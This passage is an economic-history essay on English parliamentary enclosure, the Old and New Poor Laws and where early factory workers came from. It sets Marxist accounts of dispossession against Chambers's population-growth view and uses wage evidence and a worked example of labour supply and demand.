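# Enclosure, poor laws and factory labour in industrialising England, and what they show about employers' demand for workers

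## Land, poor relief and the first factories in England, 1750 to 1850

In 1750 most English families lived in the countryside and farmed, spun, wove, or did some of each. By 1851 more than half the population lived in towns, and in the mills of Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire people worked set hours at machines they did not own. Historians disagree about why these people went to work in the mills. One account is that landowners and Parliament drove them off the land, by ending old rights to shared pasture and tightening poor relief, until mill work was the best living left to them. The other is that a growing population went where the pay was better. The dispute bears on current arguments about whether machines, including AI, will leave people without work, because the trouble mill owners took to find and keep workers suggests how much they needed them.

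### The open-field village

The parish, usually a village and its land, was the unit that mattered most to country people. In 1750, farmers in many parishes, especially in the Midlands, still worked open fields. These were two or three very large unfenced areas of cropland, where each farmer held long thin strips scattered among everyone else's. Munro (2012), in *The 'Agricultural Revolution' of the 17th–19th Centuries*, describes the usual three-field rotation. Villagers sowed one field in autumn with wheat or rye and another in spring with oats, barley, peas or beans, and left the third fallow so that the soil could recover. They rotated the fields each year, so every field bore two crops in three years.

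At the start of the 1790s, Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, still had open fields and common land. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) reproduces its map, which shows three open fields, meadows running down to the river, a marsh, separate pastures for cows and horses, and rough grazing called the "common wolds". Only the owner or tenant of a strip could plough it. After the harvest, anyone with common rights could graze animals on the stubble, as well as on the fallow field, the mown meadow and the permanent pasture. Some could also cut turf or gorse for fuel, or dig stone and clay. A local court under the lord of the manor set the dates and the "stint", the number of animals each person could put out.

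Only people with common rights could use common land. The Cambridge historian Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, explains that these rights came either with land in the common fields or with particular houses, called "common-right cottages". Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 such houses in 1798, each with the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64% of the men in the village but only 13 to 18% of the tenants of these houses, and they owned only 2 or 3% of the houses. Farmers held 69% of the tenancies, and some farmers held several. From this and similar cases in the south-east Midlands, Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century.

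That figure probably holds for parishes where rights came with land or with listed cottages, but it fits less well where they came with residence. At Burton Latimer in Northamptonshire, according to a local history at burtonlatimer.info adapted from a book on commoners, any householder who could get a cow could graze it on an 800-acre wold, and on the stubble too for a few shillings. A count of common-right cottages would miss these householders. It is hard to say how many parishes resembled Burton Latimer, and much of the argument about enclosure depends on that number.

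### From petition to award

Enclosure abolished common rights and replaced scattered strips with compact farms, which their holders then fenced. Landowners had been enclosing land by private agreement for centuries, but all of them had to consent before a whole parish could be enclosed this way, so piecemeal enclosure was common. At Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire, which Heldring and colleagues consider more typical than Barton, one large farm was already 72% enclosed, and the rest was in open fields or claims on the commons. An act of Parliament let the larger owners overrule those who refused.

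The promoters of an enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill and held a public meeting. They fixed their petition to the church door for three summer Sundays, then sent it to Parliament with a list of every landowner, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. A committee of MPs checked the bill against the House's standing orders and, if it found no fault, recommended a vote. The act named a surveyor and commissioners, usually three. They invited claims to rights in the land, displayed them so that others could dispute them, mapped the parish and staked out new roads and allotments. Their final decision, the award, gave each recognised owner a block of land in place of strips and common rights. Anyone who objected could appeal to the county magistrates or the Court of Chancery. At Kingston Deverill the commissioners took just over three years, from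 June 1782 to August 1785. The Berkshire Record Office's *The processes of parliamentary enclosure* gives one to ten years as the ordinary range from the landowners' first agreement to the award.

Accounts differ on how much consent the promoters of an enclosure needed. The Berkshire guide gives the legal minimum as a simple majority by value of land. Heldring and colleagues find no official figure before 1836, when Parliament specified two thirds. Until then people spoke of three quarters or four fifths, and some bills passed with less. In both accounts consent was measured by the value of land, so the views of a man who had a cow but no land did not count. At Burton Latimer 78 people, representing almost half the parish, signed a petition against the enclosure bill of 1803. About two thirds of them neither owned nor rented land. The House of Commons recorded only how much land the opponents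 owned, and the bill passed. In exchange for the 800-acre wold, the commissioners gave about 73 acres for the relief of the poor.

Enclosure was also expensive. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate that surveys, commissioners, lawyers, roads and fences cost at least £12 an acre on average. A farmer with 20 acres would have owed about £240 at once, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. A smallholder who could not borrow might have to sell the land.

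After the enclosure award at Barton, three families owned 63% of the parish: Marmaduke Nelson Graburn's, William Graburn's, and George and Sarah Uppleby's. All three had pushed for enclosure. The Upplebys had also owned the tithes, a claim on about a tenth of farm output, and the commissioners gave them land in place of that claim. Because part of the 63% replaced income the Upplebys already had, the figure on its own does not measure what the three families gained at their neighbours' expense.

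UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* reports that acts of Parliament enclosed about 6.8 million acres between 1604 and 1914, just over a fifth of England. According to UK Parliament's *Key dates*, Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure acts in that period, 3,828 of them between 1750 and 1819.

### Poor relief and settlement

The parish also looked after its poor. Under acts of 1597–98 and 1601, the core of the Old Poor Law, parish officers called overseers levied a local property tax, the poor rate. They used it to support the old and the sick and to apprentice poor children, and they were also meant to find work for the able-bodied. Spending grew from 1.0% of national output in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20, according to a history of the system by George Boyer of Cornell University. Most people on relief received it at home. In the south and east, a rising share of them were men of working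 age. Some were farm labourers whom nobody would employ in winter, and others had more children than their wages could feed. The best-known form of help was the allowance system. In May 1795, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed every household head, employed or not, a weekly income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Parishes usually used such scales only when food prices were high.

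Each person could claim relief from only one parish, their parish of settlement. People acquired a settlement by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or a long enough spell of employment. The Settlement Act of 1662 let a parish remove newcomers within forty days of arrival if its officers thought them likely to need relief. From 1795 parishes could remove only people who had applied for relief. Adam Smith thought settlement seriously hindered workers from moving. Boyer interprets the evidence as showing that parishes used their powers selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families, so a healthy young man looking for work had less to fear. Some parishes also sent relief to their own people living elsewhere, which made it easier for them to leave without giving up their claim.

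Rising costs, attacks by economists such as Thomas Malthus and a revolt of farm labourers in 1830–31 brought down the old system of poor relief. After a royal commission reported, Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, the basis of the New Poor Law. The Act grouped parishes into unions under three national commissioners, who aimed to give able-bodied people relief only inside a workhouse. By 1839 most rural parishes belonged to a union, and most unions had a workhouse or were building one. The industrial north resisted, and historians still dispute how strictly local officials followed the rules. Real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841.

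### Cottage and factory

Long before there were factories, many English people made goods for sale. In the cottage trades, a merchant or his agent delivered wool or yarn to a family's home, came back for the finished thread or cloth, and paid by the piece. The family used its own or a rented spinning wheel or loom, worked at its own pace, and could stop work for the harvest. A factory owner provided the building, the machines and the power, at first from a water wheel and later from a steam engine. Because one water wheel or engine drove all the machines, the workers had to be there at the same time, and the owner set the hours.

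*When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) counts weavers at home as manufacturing workers alongside factory hands, so a rise in manufacturing need not mean that any new mills opened. The distinction between home and factory work mattered even more to families in the south and east, where women and children earned their wages largely from spinning, lace-making and straw-plaiting. Boyer dates the decline of wool spinning, the largest of these trades, to the late eighteenth century, and the decline of lace-making and straw-plaiting to the early nineteenth. Meanwhile, the concentration of textile production in Lancashire and the West Riding was creating more work for women and children there.

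### People, towns and farm work

England had no census before 1801. *What was the size of the English population before the first census* (Oeppen, 2024) describes how Cambridge demographers estimated earlier populations from baptisms and burials in 404 parishes (about 4% of the total), with corrections for gaps. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) uses parish registers and more than a million wills and inventories to study men's occupations. Farmers were twenty times as likely as labourers to leave wills or inventories, so the researchers reweighted these records against baptism registers, which cover all classes.

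| Date | Population of England and Wales | Share living in towns | Share of men in agriculture | Land and poor relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601 | – | – | 64% | Old Poor Law in place |
| 1701 | – | – | 47% | Settlement Act in force since 1662 |
| About 1750 | 6.3 million (1751) | About a fifth | 43% (1761) | Acts of Parliament become the normal route to enclosure |
| About 1800 | 8.8 million (1801) | About a third | Little change | Speenhamland scale, 1795 |
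| About 1820 | 12.3 million (1821) | – | 42% (1813–20) | Relief spending at its peak |
| 1851 | About 18 million | Over half | 28% | New Poor Law since 1834 |

In the urban column, the 1750 figure covers all of Britain and counts only towns of more than 5,000 people, while the 1851 figure includes places half that size. The true rise was therefore somewhat smaller than the column shows.

The share of men working in agriculture fell by 36 percentage points between 1601 and 1851, and more than half of that fall (21 points) came by 1761, before the first big cotton mills. Many of the men who left farming in the seventeenth century became weavers, shoemakers or blacksmiths, usually working at home. Shaw-Taylor, quoted in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, takes this as a sign that Britain was industrialising more than a century before the Industrial Revolution. The share then stayed almost level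 until about 1820, while Parliament passed nearly three quarters of its enclosure acts. Because the population was doubling, a level share meant many more men working on farms. But these national figures can hide a lot of movement between villages, and they leave out women and children, on whom the early mills relied heavily.

The towns that grew fastest lay near coal. Manchester had fewer than 10,000 people in 1700 and about 89,000 in 1801. Towns took most of the population growth after 1750, but the rural population as a whole also grew. The totals do not support Davenport's (2024) stronger claim, in *The first urban society*, that almost all of the growth took place in towns and that the rural population barely grew. If a little under half of the 18 million people in 1851 lived in the country, the rural population was over eight million, more than the entire population a century earlier.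 Vision of Ireland's *Increase of the Population of England and Wales since 1651*, an extract from the 1861 census report, allows an error of no more than half a million either way in the totals, which is far too small to change this conclusion. Not every new mill hand came from a village. Births in the towns began to exceed deaths from the late eighteenth century, and by 1851 only just over half of the adults in Manchester had been born elsewhere.

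### Four meanings of "forced"

Much of the disagreement about the mills hangs on the word "forced", which people use for at least four situations.

The plainest form of compulsion was an order backed by law. Parish officers could bind a poor child to a distant mill owner as a parish apprentice, or have a newcomer without a legal settlement sent home, regardless of what the child or newcomer wanted.

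Losing a livelihood could also push people to move. No one ordered the cow-keeping householders of Burton Latimer to leave in 1803, but they had less to live on if they stayed once enclosure took their pasture. Machines could have a similar effect without any new law. A village spinner who lost her trade to a machine was in much the same position as a neighbour who had lost his pasture.

Relief could also come with conditions. After 1834 a destitute family might be offered help only inside the workhouse, and from 1842 some poor law unions without a usable workhouse gave able-bodied men outdoor relief only in return for set work. The family could refuse, and might then prefer a low-paid mill job to hunger or the workhouse.

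Last, some labourers chose to leave because they were poor. Boyer reports that the real wages of farm day labourers in fifteen southern grain counties fell by 19% between 1767–70 and 1795. A labourer who left for that reason had not been ordered to go, and he may never have held a common right or asked the parish for relief. Whether his departure was forced is partly a question of definition, but it still matters for policy because repealing a statute would not have helped him.

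Moving for higher pay is different from all of these. According to Boyer, real farm wages in the north and midlands were about 50% higher in the 1820s than in 1770, and a man could leave a tolerable place for a better one. A census records only that he moved, not why. Many people must have moved both because their living was getting worse and because they could earn more elsewhere. To tell which mattered more, we have to look at what happened to pay.

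### Labour demand, labour supply and the outside option

Labour demand is how many workers employers want to hire at each wage, and labour supply is how many people are willing to work at each wage. A person's willingness depends on their outside option, which is the best living they could get without the job. This could be farm work, weaving at home, keeping a cow on the common, parish relief, or some mixture of these.

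Suppose a mill owner can hire up to five villagers. All are equally good workers, but each extra one adds less to the mill's takings because the most useful tasks are filled first. The villagers differ in how well they could live without the mill job. The figures below are invented and in shillings a week, and each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

| Worker | Adds to the mill's takings | Outside option | Outside option after losing pasture worth 3s. | Adds to takings with a better machine |
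|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 2nd | 12 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| 3rd | 10 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| 4th | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 5th | 6 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

The mill owner hires anyone who adds at least as much as the wage, and a villager accepts any wage that at least matches what they can get elsewhere. At the start, three people work in the mill for a wage between 9s. and 10s. A fourth would add 8s. but can get 11s. elsewhere, so no wage is acceptable to both the owner and the villager.

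If enclosure takes from each villager a pasture worth 3s. a week, the fourth villager's outside option falls to 8s., which equals the value he would add to the mill, and the mill employs four people at 8s. If instead the villagers keep the pasture and the owner installs a better machine that makes each worker worth 3s. more, the mill employs four people at 11s. A historian who knew only the number of workers would see the same growth in both cases. Wages would distinguish them, because they fall when villagers lose a living and rise when the owner's demand grows. In real parishes the two changes could overlap. A labourer who had no common rights before enclosure kept the same outside option, unless enclosure also altered the amount of farm work.

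Poor relief can be analysed in the same way. An allowance at home improves the outside option of someone thinking of leaving, particularly if moving away puts the claim at risk, and a workhouse worsens it. The comparison does not apply to parish apprentices, since these children could not refuse their placements.

The example also shows that an employer may search for workers because another one would add more than the wage. With the old machine, a fourth worker would add only 8s., less than the 10s. wage, so the owner has no reason to look for one. With the new machine, that worker adds 11s., so at the same wage the owner gains by spending up to a shilling a week on finding somebody. But an owner who asks the parish for apprentices may want workers only if he can pay them less than any free villager would accept. In that case, his request is not evidence that he would hire at a higher wage.

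## Two explanations of where factory workers came from

Both sides agree that by 1850 most English workers owned no land and lived on wages, but they disagree about how this happened. Karl Marx and the historians who followed him thought that landowners, with Parliament's help, had taken away poor people's other ways of making a living. J. D. Chambers, an economic historian at Nottingham, thought that country families had more surviving children than the villages could employ, and that the surplus went to the towns and coalfields.

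### Marx and Dobb on the loss of the land

In *Capital, Volume One* (1867), Marx asked where the first employers and wage-earners came from. An employer needs money to pay wages and buy machines, but he makes that money by employing people, so some earlier process must have created both groups. Marx called this process "primitive accumulation", meaning original accumulation. Economists of his day said that thrifty people had saved while lazy ones had squandered what they had. Marx compared this account to the story of Adam and the apple, and instead defined primitive accumulation as "the historical process of divorcing the producer from the means of production", chiefly land, animals and tools. A wage-earner had to be free in two senses: no lord owned his labour, and he had no property that would let him live without selling his labour.

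In Marx's account, the enclosure acts came late in a process that began in the last third of the fifteenth century, when lords drove tenants off ploughland to make sheep pasture. At the Reformation the Crown gave away the church's estates or sold them cheaply, and the new owners evicted the existing tenants. After 1660 the great landowners turned their feudal holdings into outright private property. By about 1750, he wrote, the independent small farmers had disappeared, and by the 1790s so had the last of the labourers' common land. The acts completed the process and helped to "set free" country people for manufacturing. He also asked whether anyone had paid the rural population a farthing for the 3,511,770 acres of common land enclosed between 1801 and 1831, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that labourers had no common land left by then.

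On these dates, most of the separation came before the first big cotton mills. Proof that the acts passed after 1750 moved few people would therefore undermine only the last stage of Marx's account. But a process lasting three centuries cannot by itself explain why Lancashire mills found workers in the 1780s. Saville (1969), defending Marx in *Primitive Accumulation and Early Industrialization in Britain*, calls the timing "an interesting but not a fundamental question", but it seems fairly fundamental to explaining how the mills found workers.

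Later research supports Marx's claim that small owners disappeared early better than it supports his account of how they lost their land. The herald and statistician Gregory King estimated in 1688 that England had about 180,000 families of freeholders and 150,000 of tenant farmers. By the later eighteenth century, small owner-occupiers held only 11 to 14% of the farmland, according to an estimate Saville takes from Chambers's own co-author, G. E. Mingay. Saville follows the historian H. J. Habakkuk in putting the worst decades between 1660 and 1740, when low and erratic prices and heavy taxes made many small owners sell. Owners who sold for these reasons did not lose their land through an enclosure act. Saville responds by blaming the whole set of laws and markets that favoured large estates, rather than enclosure alone.

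Maurice Dobb, a Cambridge economist, brought Marx's argument to a new generation of historians. *Studies in the development of capitalism* (Dobb, 1970), first published in 1946, opens its chapter on the working class with the American colonies. Few settlers would work for wages in places such as New England, where the authorities granted land in small lots at a nominal price or on easy credit, but large proprietors and a class of wage-earners emerged in places such as Virginia, where they sold it in large blocks. Dobb inferred that the supply of wage-earners depends on who can get land, and he dismissed as idyllic the idea that England's wage-earners existed simply because there were more people than the soil could feed. Virginia's planters relied heavily on slaves and indentured servants, which weakens the colony as an example of a wage-earning class but fits Dobb's larger point, since free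 people who could get land were hard to hire.

Cohen and Weitzman (1975) later tried to restate the argument with a mathematical model. They start from a medieval lord who valued his land for the number of followers and soldiers it gave him, and who took from them only what custom allowed. A landlord who wants income, by contrast, has no reason to keep a family whose work adds less than it costs. Enclosure gave him the legal power to remove such families. Output and rents could then rise while people left the land for a lower standard of living, which is how Marx could regard enclosure as both progress and disaster. Cohen and Weitzman defend that logic but concede that modern research has raised serious doubts about a direct connection between enclosure and the industrial workforce.

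### What families lost with the commons

Enclosure drove people to the mills only if the commons had given labouring families a living outside wages, enclosure removed it, village employers did not hire the people who then needed work, and those people ended up in factories. Hammond and Hammond (1911) make the fullest case for the first two of these conditions in *The Village Labourer*.

In an unenclosed village, they write, a labourer's family supplemented his wages with fuel and grazing from the common, perhaps a little corn from a strip, and what his wife and children earned at home. David Davies, a clergyman who collected labourers' household budgets, reckoned that a man could cut nearly a year's fuel in a week, at a cost of about ten shillings, counting his lost wages. Five families at Sidlesham who had to buy their fuel paid an average of £2 8s. a year, a difference of around four weeks'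 pay. Gleaning, the gathering of ears left after the harvest, brought one Shropshire family three or four bushels of wheat, worth six or seven weeks' pay. Families could lose this even without an enclosure act, because in 1788 a majority of the judges in the Court of Common Pleas held that gleaners had no legal right to enter the fields.

On Otmoor, a wet common of some 4,000 acres near Oxford, cottagers lost the common even though the 1815 enclosure act provided compensation. Before enclosure, everyone in the surrounding townships could put out animals without limit, and a cottager with a large flock of geese sometimes cleared £20 a year, about what a labourer earned on eight shillings a week. Under the act, a cottager could claim an allotment only by paying a share of the draining and dividing costs, and then had to fence it. Most could not, and in 1819 speculators were buying their shares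 at £5 each. In September 1830 about a thousand people walked the seven-mile boundary and pulled down every fence on the way.

A local proprietor defended the enclosure in an Oxford newspaper. He argued that the villagers were mostly tenants, so any right went with the house and any compensation belonged to the landlord, and that "the poor, as such, had no right to the common whatever." This was probably sound law, which was what made E. P. Thompson so angry. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules drawn up by a parliament of property owners. He thought the landowners had won by getting the law to recognise titles and ignore customs. One can accept this judgement about justice without believing that the people of Otmoor moved to Manchester to work in factories.

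The Hammonds found it difficult to suppose that many day labourers in the old village had neither land nor common rights. Shaw-Taylor's counts of tenancies in the south-east Midlands suggest almost the opposite, that about 85% of farm labourers there had no common rights. Part of the gap arises because a list of rights and their holders misses people who used a common by habit or permission. An official inquiry that the Hammonds cite, made over a journey of 1,600 miles, found that cottagers had often kept cows without any legal right and received no compensation at enclosure. But the Hammonds had no count of their own, and "often" could mean a fifth of cottagers or two thirds.

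The evidence that villages then failed to employ these people is patchier. At Merton in Oxfordshire, enclosure came with engrossing, the merging of small farms into large ones, and the number of farmers fell from about twenty-five to five or six. The displaced tenants became labourers and within a few years needed parish relief. The remaining farmers, who paid the rates, cut relief to the minimum and stopped hiring live-in servants, who might have gained a settlement. Young people left, the farmers had the empty cottages pulled down, and by 1821 the parish had thirty houses. Landowners could also reduce the amount of work by turning ploughland into pasture. Marx quotes an eighteenth-century writer who described lordships in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire that had 1,500 acres under the plough before enclosure and fewer than 50 after. Both accounts come from critics who picked severe cases.

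The evidence closest in time that enclosure sent people to the factories is a 1797 petition, in which the commoners of Raunds in Northamptonshire told Parliament that enclosure would drive their neighbours "in vast Crowds, into manufacturing Towns". They said that other enclosures had already done this, but they were arguing against a bill and offered no numbers. The Hammonds say only that the ruined small farmer went to America or an industrial town, or became a day labourer. They also maintain that the settlement laws kept labourers from leaving their villages, and Marx likened those laws to an edict that bound Russian peasants to the soil. If the Hammonds and Marx were right about these laws, fewer of the dispossessed can have reached the mills.

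People of very different politics have accepted this explanation. The Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian organisation, argues that a factory job could attract a worker only if it was better than what the worker was leaving, and blames the enclosure acts for making the alternative so bad. Its essay relies on the Hammonds and adds no new evidence, but it shows how a person can choose factory work freely and still do so because a law made the alternatives worse.

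### Contemporaries who wanted labourers to depend on wages

Supporters of enclosure at the time often said openly that they wanted it to push commoners into regular wage labour. In the 1790s the Board of Agriculture, a publicly funded body that promoted better farming, commissioned reports on each county, and Hammond and Hammond collected some of the reporters' views of commoners. Bishton, reporting on Shropshire in 1794, objected that using common land "operates upon the mind as a sort of independence". He predicted that once the commons had gone, "the labourers will work every day in the year", their children would start work early, and the lower ranks would be properly subordinate. Billingsley, reporting on Somerset in 1795, described a man with a cow or two, a hog and a few geese who wasted half-days strolling after his animals until "day labour becomes disgusting". Middleton feared that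 free fuel and grazing in Middlesex taught the poor to live "without labour, or at least with as little as possible". Another writer, Arbuthnot, complained that commoners who were offered work would say they had to look up their sheep or get their cow out of the pound.

Some contemporaries linked this to manufacturing. Marx quotes Richard Price, a minister and writer on population who opposed the merging of farms. Price predicted that small farmers would have to work for others, that more labour might result "because there will be more compulsion to it", and that towns and manufactures would grow as people went to them for jobs. One of Price's opponents accepted much of this forecast and welcomed it. He wrote that if turning little farmers into men who had to work for others produced more labour, the nation should wish for it, because the merged farms would produce more and leave a surplus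 for manufactures.

These passages are good evidence that some labourers had an alternative good enough to let them refuse day work, since farmers and their friends had no reason to invent a labourer who turned it down because he had a cow. They are much weaker evidence of where labourers went. The county reporters wanted regular workers for farmers, and Bishton's labourer, working every day of the year, would still be in Shropshire. If enclosure had the effect Bishton hoped for, it would have kept people in the village on worse terms, which is closer to what Chambers found than to the idea that labourers left for the mills.

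Arthur Young, the best-known advocate of the new farming, had promoted enclosure, but after studying the acts he concluded that nineteen out of twenty had injured the poor. He proposed spending £20 million on cottages and land for half a million families. The president of the Board let him print the plan only on the understanding that the Board had nothing to do with it, and Parliament ignored it in the general enclosure act of 1801.

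### Chambers and the growing villages

Chambers (1953), in *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution*, answered Dobb with the population history of particular places, above all the Nottinghamshire villages he knew. The parishes and counties where enclosure happened grew, whereas they should have shrunk if enclosure had emptied the countryside. Saville, a critic who summarises Chambers carefully, reports that he relied on a remark by Arthur Redford, an earlier historian of migration, that no county's population fell from one census to the next in the lifetime of the journalist William Cobbett, who died in 1835.

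Chambers explained the growth by the demand for farm labour. The new crop rotations put turnips and clover on land that had lain fallow every third year. Turnips need hoeing, and the extra fodder lets a farmer keep more animals through the winter, which also takes labour. Enclosed land needs hedges and ditches, and ploughing up old waste created new work. On this view, a cottager lost his cow through enclosure, but he or his son got more days of paid work. Chambers also believed that small owner-farmers had survived in some numbers, and had even recovered a little while wartime prices were high. Village employment rose, but births exceeded deaths by so much that it could not keep up with the population. Snell (2012), in *Enclosure and employment*, a chapter that dates from 1985, quotes Chambers as saying that the wage-earning class came from "the natural increase of the peasant population",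 which happened silently and without compulsion.

Chambers accepted that some dispossessed people went into industry, but said that most of these came from "the unabsorbed surplus, not from the main body". He asked whether enclosure was the institution that had created England's landless class, and did not try to explain why the country had such a class at all. Snell remarks that Chambers's argument became a virtual orthodoxy, and that others often repeated it in stronger terms than he had used.

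In his 1965 history of European industrialisation, which Saville quotes, David Landes wrote that recent research had invalidated the idea of cottagers uprooted and driven into the mills. He argued that the agricultural counties had doubled their population between 1750 and 1830, and that the areas with most enclosure had grown most. The doubling is less striking because England and Wales as a whole had nearly doubled their population by 1821, nine years earlier. The farming counties must have lost some people to the rest of the country, though on these figures not very many before 1830.

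The arguments of Marx and the Hammonds don't depend on the enclosure commissioners having meant to supply mills with workers, because a family that could no longer feed a cow was worse off whatever the commissioners intended. E. L. Jones, another follower of Chambers, therefore picked an easy target when he mocked the notion that the commissioners were "a kind of capitalist press-gang". He also agreed that enclosure had made rural labourers dependent on wages sooner.

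### Pay, short moves, town births and the Irish

Chambers's surplus of young people explains why some had to leave home, but not why they chose a mill district. His allies explain that choice by pay. On Boyer's figures, real farm wages rose in the north and midlands after 1770, but fell in the southern grain counties in the late eighteenth century. If the main change in the north had been the arrival of destitute villagers, wages there would probably have fallen. Instead, farmers near the mills seem to have been competing with them for workers. But the wage gap between north and south lasted, which is a problem for this explanation. If southern labourers had known of the higher pay and been free to move, enough of them should have gone north to narrow the gap. Apparently, the people with the most to gain from moving did not move in large numbers.

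Distance is one possible reason. In *Labour Migration in England* (1926), Redford argued that most people moved only a short way. A growing town drew people from nearby villages, and others from a little further out took their places. This makes it harder to argue that enclosure supplied the mills with workers, since the open fields that Parliament enclosed lay mostly in the Midlands, and Raunds is more than a hundred miles from Manchester. Enclosure there could still have affected the mill towns through a chain of short moves, but each move weakens the connection with a particular enclosure. Lancashire itself had few open fields to enclose, and its enclosures were mainly of moor and waste.

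Many mill workers, especially the younger ones, had not moved, because the towns were by now also growing through births. Just under half of Manchester's inhabitants in 1851 had been born there, but among adults aged 20 and over the share was only a little more than a quarter. A woman born in Manchester in 1815 might be the daughter of a man who had left an enclosed village five years earlier, yet the census would count her as a native. Birthplaces therefore understate how much of the workforce descended from country people, and they do not show why the parents left.

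The Irish fit neither explanation in its usual English form. English enclosure acts had not displaced them, and they did not come from England's own population growth. The 1841 census, the first to ask about birthplace, found about 290,000 Irish-born people in England and Wales. By 1851, after the potato famine, there were about 520,000. They were only about 3% of the population, but they clustered in Lancashire and other industrial districts, where they made up a much larger share of the labourers. In Ireland, a fast-growing population lived on very small rented plots, landlords sometimes cleared several villages at once, as Marx noted, and the main crop failed after 1845. Many of the migrants could fairly be described as driven out, particularly in the famine years. Their arrival also weakens any claim that English mills could not have grown without dispossessing English villagers, because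 owners could draw on Ireland's poor. But it cannot explain where the first mills found their workers, because far fewer Irish people had come by then.

### What growing villages can and cannot show

Saville accepts that village populations rose and that enclosure generally increased the demand for farm labour. But he objects that these populations grew more slowly than that of the country as a whole, so people must have been leaving. In 1801 about two thirds of the 8.8 million people in England and Wales, or a little under six million, lived in the countryside. At the national rate of growth, the rural population would have reached roughly 12 million by 1851, but it was only a little over eight million. The missing three to four million were people who left, the children they had elsewhere, and residents of villages that grew large enough to count as towns. Chambers's villages could therefore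 grow at every census even as many workers left.

The timing of that outflow fits Saville's explanation less well. By his own account, it was growing fast in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and most rural parishes reached their highest population between 1820 and 1850. Parliament had passed nearly three quarters of its enclosure acts by 1819. If people left because they had lost the commons, many left long after losing them. Karl Polanyi dated the decisive push later, to the New Poor Law of 1834.

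Saville also replies that most of the extra children were born to parents with no land to leave them, because wage-earners were already the largest group in the countryside by the middle of the eighteenth century. He accuses Chambers and Mingay of hiding this by including farmers who employed nobody in their ratio of eleven labourers to four farmers for 1831. Counting only farmers who hired labour, Saville finds 144,600, against 686,000 labouring families, or nearly five families to each farmer. He concludes that population growth enlarged the class of wage-earners because earlier generations had already lost their land.

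This argument has some merit, but land would have protected a growing population only up to a point. A smallholder with 20 acres and four surviving sons can give each son five acres, or give one the farm and send three out to work. Chambers emphasised the Isle of Axholme in Lincolnshire, where small owners had kept their land, and Saville concedes that such districts also produced sons and daughters who had to live by wages. Peasants kept their land in France and most of the rest of Europe, and those countries built factories too, though later. Dispossession may have made England's mills easier to staff and perhaps led to their being built earlier, but factories could develop without it.

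Population growth also depended partly on the economy. Chambers found that marriages in his Nottinghamshire villages rose from the middle of the century as the demand for labour rose, and Arthur Young had thought that employment creates population because people marry early when there is work. If so, some of the surplus existed because farms and village industries had been hiring twenty years before. The growth would then be less "natural" than Chambers's phrase suggests, but this does not support the idea that enclosure emptied the villages.

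A more damaging objection is that his comparison leaves out how many people would have left if the common had stayed open. Imagine a parish of 400 people, enclosed in 1780, where births exceed deaths by 200 over the next forty years. In 1820 it has 500 inhabitants. The parish has grown by a quarter, as Chambers would point out, and 100 people have left, as Saville would. These figures are compatible with opposite effects of enclosure. If 40 people would have left anyway, enclosure drove out another 60, even though the parish grew. If 140 would have left without enclosure, the new farm work kept 40 of them at home.

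The nearest available substitute is a similar parish that kept its commons, but Chambers's evidence from such comparisons was weak. Crafts (1978), in *Enclosure and Labor Supply Revisited*, disputed both his claim that enclosed villages grew faster than villages with common land and his evidence that farm improvements had employed the extra people. Even a good comparison could mislead, because landowners did not choose parishes to enclose at random. If they preferred places with good soil and rising demand for food, those places might have grown faster anyway, making any harm from enclosure hard to see.

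### The factual questions between them

Chambers's surplus and the pull of northern wages usually appear together as one explanation, but they predict opposite effects on wages. Young people whom the village cannot employ will push wages down where they arrive, as dispossessed cottagers would, whereas rising demand for labour pushes wages up. It is therefore better to separate dispossession, surplus population and labour demand as possible causes, and to ask what evidence we would expect if each were the main one.

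| Question | Loss of common rights | Population growth | Higher pay in mill districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many labouring families used the commons? | Many, with or without a legal right | Could be few or many | Could be few or many |
| What happened to farm work after enclosure? | It fell, or lasted fewer months of the year | It held up or grew, but more slowly than the population | It could have grown, with farmers raising pay to keep workers |
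| Did enclosed parishes lose more people than similar open ones? | Yes | No | No, if equally close to the mills |
| Where did mill workers come from? | Recently enclosed villages | Wherever births most outran jobs, including the towns and Ireland | Places near enough to hear of the pay and reach it |
| What happened to wages in the mill districts as people arrived? | They fell or stagnated | They fell or stagnated | They rose |

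## Whether enclosure sent villagers to the factory towns

### What families lost, and which families

The fuel and gleaned corn in the Hammonds' examples were together worth about a fifth of a labourer's yearly earnings, though the figures come from different families in different counties. A family with animals on the common had more to lose. Access clearly mattered to those who had it, so the argument is mostly about how many people used the commons.

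Women and children did much of this work, so the economic historian Jane Humphries put them at the centre of *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990). *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?* (Duan, 2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, draws on Humphries and others to list what women lost: eggs, dairy produce and manure from their animals, the fuel they gathered and the corn they gleaned. No employer paid for any of this, so it does not appear in wage records. Sara Horrell and Deborah Oxley, whom Duan cites, concluded that enclosing common land worsened farm families' diets enough to affect their height.

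Shaw-Taylor's research helps show how many people lost by enclosure, rather than how much they lost. His earlier article, *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), documents who held pasture rights in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. Most labourers there had none before enclosure, so enclosure cannot have made them dependent on wages by taking their grazing. This is stronger evidence about grazing than about fuel and gleaning, because families often gathered fuel and gleaned by custom alone.

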